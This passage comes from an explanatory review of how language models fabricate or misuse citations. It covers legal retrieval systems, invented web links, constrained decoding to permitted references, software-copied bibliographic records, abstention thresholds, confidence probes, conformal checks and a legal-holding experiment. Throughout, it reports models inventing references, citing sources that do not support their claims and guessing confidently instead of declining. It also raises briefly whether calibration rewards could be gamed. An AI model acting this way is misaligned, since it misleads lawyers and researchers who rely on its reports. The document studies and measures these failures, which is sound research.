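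They built eight systems by combining two search methods, BM25 and a neural one called E5, with four models. The test had 317 questions, 149 in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil law. Three of the results on the GDPR show how far the two rates can diverge:

| System | Claims per answer | Faulty claims | Answers with a faulty claim |
|---|---|---|---|
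| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

The GPT-5 system's claims were wrong a third as often as the Mixtral system's, but it made three times as many claims per answer, so its answers were about equally likely to contain an error. The per-answer error rate of 20.1% matters most to a lawyer who pastes a whole answer into a brief. For someone who plans to check every statement, the per-claim rate of 1.5% is more relevant. They would have to read about 67 claims, on average, to find one error, and their attention could easily flag well before that.

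Across both bodies of law, the share of answers with a faulty claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. The 8.3% may be too low. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, and for the same system it is 16.6%. The stricter rate couldn't be higher if both were based on the same judgments, so the two probably come from different comparisons.

Systems had particular trouble with questions that had a false premise. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. A search for this will find real passages about assessments, but probably none stating that no such registry exists, so the model has to infer this from the lack of any mention. Many systems instead answered as if the premise were true.

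The main test had only 13 false-premise questions. A second set of 142 questions, written by a legal expert, had many more. In that set, false-premise questions led to faulty answers more often than general research questions did in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the worst case, E5 with Llama on civil law, 54.8% of answers to false-premise questions were faulty, compared with 19.2% for general research questions.

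Magesh and colleagues found the opposite, that the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. Their grading explains some of this, because for these questions alone they accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. The commercial tools may also be better at handling false premises. Retrieval doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself, though some systems seem to handle it well anyway.

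### Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot with web search usually cites web addresses, and it can invent those too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented.

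Two of the ten were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3% counted as invented. OpenAI's gave 41 per question, of which 3.5% counted as invented. Rao and colleagues combine the two and conclude that agents invent links about twice as often as models with ordinary search. But most of the agents' links came from Google's, and OpenAI's had a lower rate of invented links than six of the eight ordinary models, so the evidence is more about Google's agent than about agents in general.

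It is doubtful that the rates of invented links are lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues call them, because the archive has never copied many real pages, and a link to a real page that died without a copy counts as invented. The rates of dead links don't depend on the archive. In a second test, on expert questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The medical rates were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

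Dead links are also easy to repair. When the researchers gave the same three models a small program for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%, from 16.0% in the case of GPT-5.1. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. It helped much less with GPT-5-nano, a very small model, which kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

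More recent models seem to invent fewer addresses. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people, and also tested models from the first half of 2026. In both the conversations and the tests, 1% to 2% of cited addresses appeared to be invented. The questions differed from those in the earlier study, so we can't be sure how much of the drop is due to better models.

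Their check of individual claims was less encouraging, with only 30% to 46% supported by the citation that directly followed. Some of the others were supported by a different citation in the same answer. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search had returned and the answer never cited. Those claims may well be true, but the answer doesn't show readers the source, and the nearest link leads to a page that doesn't mention the point. At least another 15% or so of claims had no support in anything the search returned.

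### Real sources, misused

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the effect of search. It tested models with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite sources for their claims on every topic except programming. Software then opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and judged separately whether each reference was real and correct and whether the source supported the claim. It agreed with human graders on 97% of references and 88% of claims.

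In one failure, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a real collection of test questions, but said that it covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Search reduced errors much more on medical guidelines than on legal questions. On medical guidelines, the error rate fell from 85.6% of claims to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2. On legal questions, it fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus but rose slightly for GPT-5.2, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

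For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was at fault. A claim counted as an error if either judgment went against it, so subtracting the bad references from the total leaves the claims that misuse a sound reference:

| Share of claims, research questions | GPT-5.2, memory | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, memory | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
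| Sound reference, claim not supported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| All errors | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

With search, both models gave far fewer bad references. GPT-5.2 misused sound references almost exactly as often as before, while Opus misused them half as often. Opus's advantage may be partly due to the kind of source it cited. It cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to open and summarize correctly, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link, so they had to write about papers they had not read in full. Both models date from late 2025, and later ones may read their sources better.

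This shift makes a quick check of the references less useful. When GPT-5.2 worked from memory, looking up its references could have caught 28 of the 75 errors in every hundred claims. With search on, the same check would have caught six of 53, and finding the rest would have required reading the sources.

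## Restricting the model to references that exist

A system that cites stored passages by number can't invent a paper, because software fills in the reference. Constrained decoding gives a similar guarantee when the model writes out the reference itself. At each step, the software blocks any token that wouldn't continue a reference on a fixed list of permitted ones, so the finished reference is always on the list.

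### How the blocking works

At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue at least one permitted reference, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

q(t | c) = p(t | c) / Σ p(u | c) if t is in V(c), and 0 otherwise

Here c is the text so far, p is the model's own probability, and V(c) is the set of tokens that can continue a permitted reference from c. The sum runs over every token u in V(c).

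To find V(c) quickly, the software stores the list as a prefix tree, in which references that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. Suppose the list holds three papers, Chen 2019, Garcia 2021 and Garcia 2023, and each surname and year is one token. The tree starts with two branches, Chen and Garcia. The Chen branch leads only to 2019, and the Garcia branch splits into 2021 and 2023.

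Suppose the model gives Chen a probability of 60%, Garcia 30% and other surnames 10%. Blocking the other surnames raises Chen to 67% and Garcia to 33%. After Chen, the model gives 90% to 2022 and 5% to 2019. But the tree has no Chen 2022, so 2019 is the only token left and its probability rises to 100%. After Garcia, the model gives 80% to 2021 and 10% to 2023.

| Permitted reference | Model's own probability | Share of the permitted total | Probability with blocking |
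|---|---|---|---|
| Chen 2019 | 3% | 10% | 66.7% |
| Garcia 2021 | 24% | 80% | 29.6% |
| Garcia 2023 | 3% | 10% | 3.7% |

Ideally, blocking would remove the unlisted references without changing the relative chances of the others. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this formally as the goal that any two permitted strings should keep the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, Garcia 2021 starts out eight times as likely as Chen 2019 but ends up less than half as likely, because the surname was chosen without considering how likely each surname was to lead to a paper on the list.

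Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that the distortion can grow without limit as the model puts more of its probability outside the list. They call this bias universal, but their theorem shows only that a bad case exists for any given share of probability outside the list. Blocking would cause no distortion if every partial reference had the same chance of ending on the list. Still, references seem to be a risky use, because a model working from memory often puts much of its probability on papers that don't exist.

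### Scoring complete references

One remedy is to let the model write freely, discard any reference that isn't on the list, and try again. This keeps the ratios right, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing limits the number of attempts. In the example, 30% of attempts would succeed, so the software would need three or four on average. On an obscure subject it might need thousands.

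The software can also correct each step by multiplying a token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a reference on the list. For Chen that is 60% times 5%, or 3%, and for Garcia it is 30% times 90%, or 27%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 10% and 90%, the correct probabilities. But calculating the chance exactly would mean exploring every possible continuation.

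Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate that chance. On average, their method left a quarter to a fifth of the distortion that plain blocking causes, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on logical formulas and database queries, whose grammars have far fewer states than a catalogue of millions of papers, so it may not work as well for references.

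Ye and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra model. It blocks tokens as usual but records the share of the model's probability that was on allowed tokens at each step, then accepts the finished reference with a probability equal to the product of those shares. For Chen 2019 the product is 90% times 5%, or 4.5%, while for either Garcia paper it is 81%. After a rejection the software starts again. If it reaches a set number of rejections, it draws a new batch of references and picks one at random, weighted by the same products, so it always returns a reference from the list.

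Systems that generate document names mostly use beam search, which extends several partial strings at once and compares them at the end. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, which blocks tokens without rescaling the probabilities of the rest, so a finished string keeps the probability the model gave it. GENRE's developers found that this worked better than rescaling. In the example, a search that kept both surnames would compare 3% with 24% and choose Garcia 2021, while one that kept only the most likely surname would still end at Chen 2019.

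*GRAFT* (2026), which finds scientific papers by generating identifiers for them, keeps 50 candidates and ranks them by their average log-probability per token. But even a wide search can lose good candidates early. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) proves that beam search can get the top result right and still miss many other relevant documents. This is a serious fault in a literature review, though it may not matter to someone who needs only one source.

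### What goes on the list

The guarantee depends on the list of allowed references, and enforcing a format is not enough. Chen and colleagues, who measured errors in each field of a reference, forced their models' output into a fixed format with slots for title, authors, venue, year and DOI. Every reference had the required slots, but most listed the wrong authors. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that enforce a format for document identifiers in Turkish legal texts. The output still included an identifier that didn't belong to the retrieved documents between 0.06% and 3.2% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was about 3% with no examples in the prompt and under 0.5% with two.

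Each permitted string has to contain the whole reference. A system that checked each field against a separate list would allow the false citation that combines "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", a real kind of case name, with "995 F.2d 348", a real place in a reporter.

GENRE's list holds the titles of about six million Wikipedia articles, in a tree that takes up about 600 megabytes. One of its tasks was to work out which article a name in a text refers to. Blocking titles that weren't on the list raised its average score from 79.6 out of 100 to 85.1, and narrowing the list to a set of candidates for each name raised it to 88.8. Many of the remaining errors are real titles of the wrong articles.

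In *Autoregressive Search Engines*, Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from titles to any string of words in a collection. Their system, SEAL, uses a compressed index to list every token that follows a given string anywhere in the documents. After "carbon", for example, it might allow only "tax", "dioxide" and "atom". SEAL generates short strings and looks up the documents that contain them. A common phrase can occur in thousands of documents, so SEAL gives higher scores to strings that are likely given the question but rare in the collection. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) lets a model alternate between free text and text from the collection within one answer.

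### Exact quotations of the wrong passage

The same technique can force a model to quote exactly. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had two small open models follow each claim with a document's identifier and a quotation from it. They compared asking for exact quotations, blocking every token that would depart from the document, and letting the model quote freely before software substituted the most similar stored passage. The scores, out of 100, show how closely the quotations matched the passages marked as the right evidence:

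| Method | Qwen3 8B, biomedical | Gemma 3 12B, biomedical | Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | Gemma 3 12B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only | 6.2 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| Blocking | 17.4 | 20.8 | 55.1 | 30.0 |
| Substitution | 24.2 | 20.9 | 61.9 | 41.8 |

Blocking guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but on biomedical questions the quotations mostly missed the right evidence, and Gemma did better when the researchers only asked for quotations. The Wikipedia questions came with fewer documents, which probably made them easier. Document position also had a large effect, with 81.8% of citations on the biomedical questions going to the first two of the five documents supplied.

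These models are small, and larger ones would probably choose better. But choosing passages from research papers is difficult even for specialized systems. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a tool that answers questions about language-technology research only with exact extracts from papers. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for selecting the words that researchers had marked as relevant, while the best large language model scored 48.7. The paper's subtitle calls the approach "hallucination-free", which is fair if it means the tool never makes up text, but the tool could still return an extract that doesn't answer the question.

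Training can make a model quote more often, but without blocking other output it can't guarantee that the text matches a source. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, sampled several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer those that shared more text with Wikipedia. In answers from a version of Llama 2, the share of 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Software can find the matching strings quickly, but nearly half of the strings still had no match, and a model can join real phrases into a false sentence.

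### Letting software copy the text

Blocking tokens requires control over the model's probabilities at every step, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. In a simpler design, the model outputs only a pointer, such as a sentence number or the key of a catalogue record, and software inserts the stored text. The programmer Simon Willison credits an early version, called Deterministic Quoting, to Matt Yeung.

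Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how this restriction works for quotations. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model writes an answer with pointers to one or more of these sentences, and software then extracts the sentences and their positions. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic called the citations "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version warns developers who use the feature to extract data that a value may come back without a citation. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages that contain no readable text.

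The same design can copy a whole bibliographic record, including the full author list. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models often found a real paper and its first author but invented the coauthors. A better search would not fix this if the model still wrote the author list. Topaz and colleagues recommend that the search supply the full record so that the model doesn't have to complete it.

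Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, measured how much difference this makes. Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP, a free catalogue of computer-science publications, and described them as vaguely as a busy author might, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce the reference using web search alone, by copying out the DBLP record, or by passing the record's key to software that wrote the record straight to a file.

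| Result | Web search | Model copies record | Software copies record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, wrong or missing details | 23.1% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

When the model copied the record, it got no details wrong but often left out the DOI or page numbers. With web search alone, it also changed unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. Having software copy the record removed all these errors, which was guaranteed because Szeider graded the results against the same DBLP records. It did not change how often the model chose the wrong paper. The software reports an error if the model passes a key that doesn't exist, but a valid key for the wrong paper produces an accurate record of that paper. Szeider suggests showing users the candidates when a description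 fits several papers, which would probably reduce these errors but take some of the user's time.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested a less strict arrangement, in which a model corrects its own reference using a database record, on 931 papers from four disciplines. Before correction, three models with web search got every field of the reference right 50.9% of the time. The researchers attribute many of the errors to models finding the right paper and then writing its details from memory, although they acknowledge that the companies' interfaces don't show where a detail came from. Correction raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right.

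Users would probably see a smaller improvement than that, because the software appears to have looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own records, which a user asking for a reference would not have. In a version where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the identifier themselves, they got every field right about 70% of the time. Their lookups found nothing in 11.1% of cases, ranging from 2.8% in quantum computing to 18.2% in AI, where many workshop papers and preprints are missing from the databases.

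### When the right source is missing

All of these methods guarantee only that a string or record is in a particular collection, which may itself contain false entries. A list built from Google Scholar could include "Distraction-based attack prompts", the nonexistent paper that has an entry there. A source in the collection may also be irrelevant or fail to support the claim. Inserting stored quotations would have prevented the three false quotations in the *Farris* brief, but the brief could still have said that the court in *Washington* reversed a finding that the court had actually upheld.

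The list can also account for some other properties if the catalogue records them. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), for example, describes leaving out items that are too old. A legal database could leave out overruled decisions in the same way if its flags were up to date. This would be a crude filter, because a court can overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest standing. It also wouldn't show that the remaining citations include every authority a lawyer needs.

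The worst case is when the collection lacks the source and the format requires a citation. In the earlier example, Chen 2022 could be a real paper that the collection lacks. Without blocking, the model would most likely cite it, and a reader could look it up and find out whether it exists. With blocking, the model would most likely cite Chen 2019, a real paper with a correct record that may have nothing to do with the claim. If Chen 2022 doesn't exist, blocking has replaced a fabricated reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim, which could be worse for a reader with little time.

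The open-source library citeformer blocks citation numbers that don't belong to a supplied source. Its developer tested it by supplying six sources and prompting the model to cite sources 7 and 8. The model did so without the library but could not with it. However, if the format also requires a citation at that point, the model has to cite one of the six sources, even if none of them supports the claim.

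A list of permitted references can include "no source" as an option, but the model still has to choose it when appropriate. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that rejects any citation to material it did not retrieve and declines to answer if another attempt also fails its checks.

Rescaling also hides a warning sign, which is a low probability on the options that the list allows. After "Chen", the model put only 5% of its probability on a year that the list allows, and rescaling raised this to 100%. Software could record the probability before rescaling, as the method by Ye and colleagues does, and leave the citation blank when it is very low. The threshold would need testing, because the probability can also be low for harmless reasons, such as when the model would have worded or punctuated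 a title differently.

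## Declining to cite when unsure

A system should leave a citation blank when the probability that it is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving it blank has a downside too, because someone then has to find or check the source.

Suppose that sending an item to a person costs one unit, perhaps ten minutes of work, that a wrong citation costs k units, and that a right one costs nothing. If the citation has probability p of being right, giving it costs k(1 − p) on average, and declining costs 1. Citing is cheaper when k(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

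p > 1 − 1/k

If a wrong citation carries a penalty of k units and declining to cite carries a penalty of one, the system should cite only above 80% confidence when k = 5. At exactly 80%, one citation in five is wrong and carries a penalty of five units, so the average penalty for citing is one unit, the same as for declining. The threshold is 90% when k = 10 and 99% when k = 100. When k = 1, the threshold is zero, so the system should always guess.

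The value of k is a matter of judgment and must vary a good deal with what the source is cited for. Demir uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations but knows of no empirical estimate for legal research. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should set the threshold, not the company selling it.

The rule works only if p is reliable. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, but calibration alone isn't enough. If half of a model's references are fabricated and it gives every reference 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish real references from fabricated ones. The confidence also has to be higher for real references than for fabricated ones.

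### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors likely, and that hallucinations persist through the later stages of training because developers choose among models using scores that penalize caution. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

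They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. This is the earlier rule in different units. Declining gives up the point that a right answer would have earned, and a wrong answer gives up that point and also incurs the penalty, so k equals the penalty plus one. A k of 5 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points.

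In a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the questions stated that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and did slightly better than o4-mini, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2%. It had previously declined some questions that it could have got right by guessing.

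The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the question stated the scoring, the remedy improved the score at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, so that result isn't evidence about declining.

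Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't make it cautious enough. All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if it had declined every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not that developers produce overconfident models because of those scores. This seems likely, though, since companies publish such scores when they release models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a source on knee surgery won't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong one.

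### Where a confidence figure comes from

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least compute comes from the model's own token probabilities. If the probability is spread over dozens of surnames when the model names a cited author, the model is probably guessing. Entropy measures this spread, and is zero when one token has all the probability. But the probability may also be split between two wordings of the same answer, which raises the entropy without making the answer less reliable.

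Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing meanings. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into one group. If P(C) is the total probability of the answers in group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

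where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model names the first author of a paper ten times, and each answer counts equally. Ten identical names give an entropy of 0, and ten different names give 2.30. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the result is 0.64.

A third approach uses probes of the model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

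| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe that also adjusts the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The first two methods work fairly well on short answers and poorly on long ones, which are closer to a literature review or a brief. The probes worked nearly as well on text from other models, and fairly well on mathematics. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that probes for one field of a reference barely worked on another. Training on many kinds of error at once may help a probe find a more general signal.

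The best probes caught only about 70% of invented items in long text at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. When Obeso and colleagues used the probes to stop a model from answering, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. The labels came from another model with web search, which missed about a fifth of the errors in a controlled test, so the probes' true performance is uncertain.

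### Asking who wrote the paper

References allow a more specific test, which is to ask a model several times who wrote a paper and check whether its answers agree. If the model has learned a real paper, they should. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, based this test on how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They had models suggest 1,000 computer science titles, then asked in separate sessions who wrote each one. Asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

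Nearly half of the titles GPT-4 generated did not exist. Asking it three times who wrote each paper and comparing the author lists detected the fabricated titles with an AUC of 0.878. Asking it ten times whether the paper existed did about as well, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best version of the question. Combining the two kinds of question worked best. A model's answers about its own reference can therefore be informative if the software repeats the questions in fresh sessions, which Schwartz did not do in *Mata*.

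The test fails when an invented title resembles a famous one, so chimeric references are especially likely to pass. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test would also reject many real references to obscure papers, because models can rarely name their authors. Newer models recall more than the old ones tested here, but both errors follow from the method. Agrawal and colleagues themselves note that looking a title up in an index would be more accurate.

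All these methods measure a model's confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is true. A model that has learned the same mistake from many pages will repeat it consistently and with high probability.

### Training a model to report probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state a confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training that rewards right answers and penalizes both confident errors and hesitant correct answers. One worry is that a model could earn an easy reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence. Whether this pays depends on the formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model that honestly reports confidence p then expects

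p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model's expected reward rises with p, the probability that its answer is correct, and a deliberately wrong answer gets no reward, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

Companies have recently gone further with what they call System One decision models. These language models don't write text, but take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it to match its probabilities to outcomes. Demir reports that a community index lists more than 170 such models, and cites early evaluations with mixed results. The models often overstate the probability of their top answer, and their calibration shifts with the wording of the question. Jev can still give an answer a high probability when it receives no relevant information.

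### A guaranteed catch rate

If the scores are badly calibrated, a set of examples with known answers can still provide a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The technique is called conformal prediction. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, apply it to unsupported citations. They start with a small model that scores how likely a passage is to support the claim citing it. They then collect n citations that are known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the score at position

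r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. The software flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 examples and α at 10%, r is 90.

If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls in the first 90 is at least 90%, so the software catches it at least that often. This holds even if the scoring model is poor, but a poor model will also flag many sound citations. A 98% target requires at least 49 examples, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

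The threshold caught far fewer unsupported citations when they differed in kind from the examples used to set it. Goo and colleagues took their examples from a set of questions about research papers, pairing each question with passages from the same paper that did not answer it. The model gave these an average score of 0.20. They then tried the threshold on scientific claims that people had labeled as unsupported, which are harder to catch because the cited passage is on the right topic. These scored 0.50 on average, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of them caught 37%. Raising the target to 98% increased the share caught to 61%.

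Using new examples from the material being checked would restore the guarantee, but the software would flag more citations. At the original 90% threshold, it flagged only about 3% to 6% of the citations from two research systems, which left few to review, but it missed most of the harder errors.

The guarantee is also an average, so software could meet a 90% target overall while catching nearly every unsupported citation on well-covered subjects and far fewer on obscure ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many errors remain in a given document. If 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, the software will miss about five on average, and if 500 are, it will miss about 50.

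Other researchers apply conformal methods to the answer itself. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a conformal method to decide whether a model should answer a prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) filters out the most uncertain claims from an answer. However, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) identifies cases in which certification is provably impossible, and derives a lower bound on how often a system must abstain.

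### When the right legal authority is missing

Demir tested whether models decline when none of the available authorities is right. The experiment used CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits the court's short statement of what that case held. The model has to pick the missing holding from five real ones with similar wording.

Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one such item, a court cites *In re Bernal* in a passage about fair remedies. All six generative models chose the substitute holding, which concerned claims and remedies not pursued in time, while three of the four decision models correctly chose the sixth option.

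The first column below gives accuracy on the original task, where the right holding was always present. The second shows how often a model picked a holding when none was right, and the third shows how often it declined when the right one was present.

| Model | Original accuracy | Picked a wrong holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
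| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
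| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original task is a poor guide to whether it will decline to choose a holding when none is right. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the original task, but when no holding was right, pplx-decider still chose one in 56.5% of cases and Gemini in 37.8%.

Jev picked wrong holdings least often, but it declined more than a quarter of the items it could have answered. Its lead comes mostly from where its threshold is set. Its probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable items less well than pplx-decider's did, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.89. Users can adjust the threshold of a decision model, which they can't do with a model that returns only an answer. But none of the four decision models matched Gemini when set to decline answerable items as rarely as Gemini did.

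Asking a generative model for its confidence was not enough to fix the problem. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna stated an average confidence of 91% when it picked a holding even though none was right. A user with k = 10, whose threshold is 90%, would accept a typical wrong pick. A 90% cutoff still removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a suitable cutoff requires items with known answers.

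Combining two models worked better. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of items, counting both kinds of item. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, this fell to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which an item went to a person even though the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of items. That is roughly one extra unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided, so the combination is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs at least slightly more than an unnecessary review. If it costs five times as much (k = 5), the total cost per 100 items falls from 95 units to about 60. The second model added about 1% to the computing bill.

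In the remaining 9.4% of cases, both models picked the same wrong holding, so comparing the two cannot expose the error. With k = 10, the best arrangement for most model pairs reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less, but sent more than half of the items for review.

The 12.7% also understates the work left for people. Demir's score doesn't count the items where the models rightly gave no holding, but a lawyer would still need to find an authority for those. When they are included, more than a third of the items ended without a citation. This share depends heavily on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31% and nobody has measured in practice.

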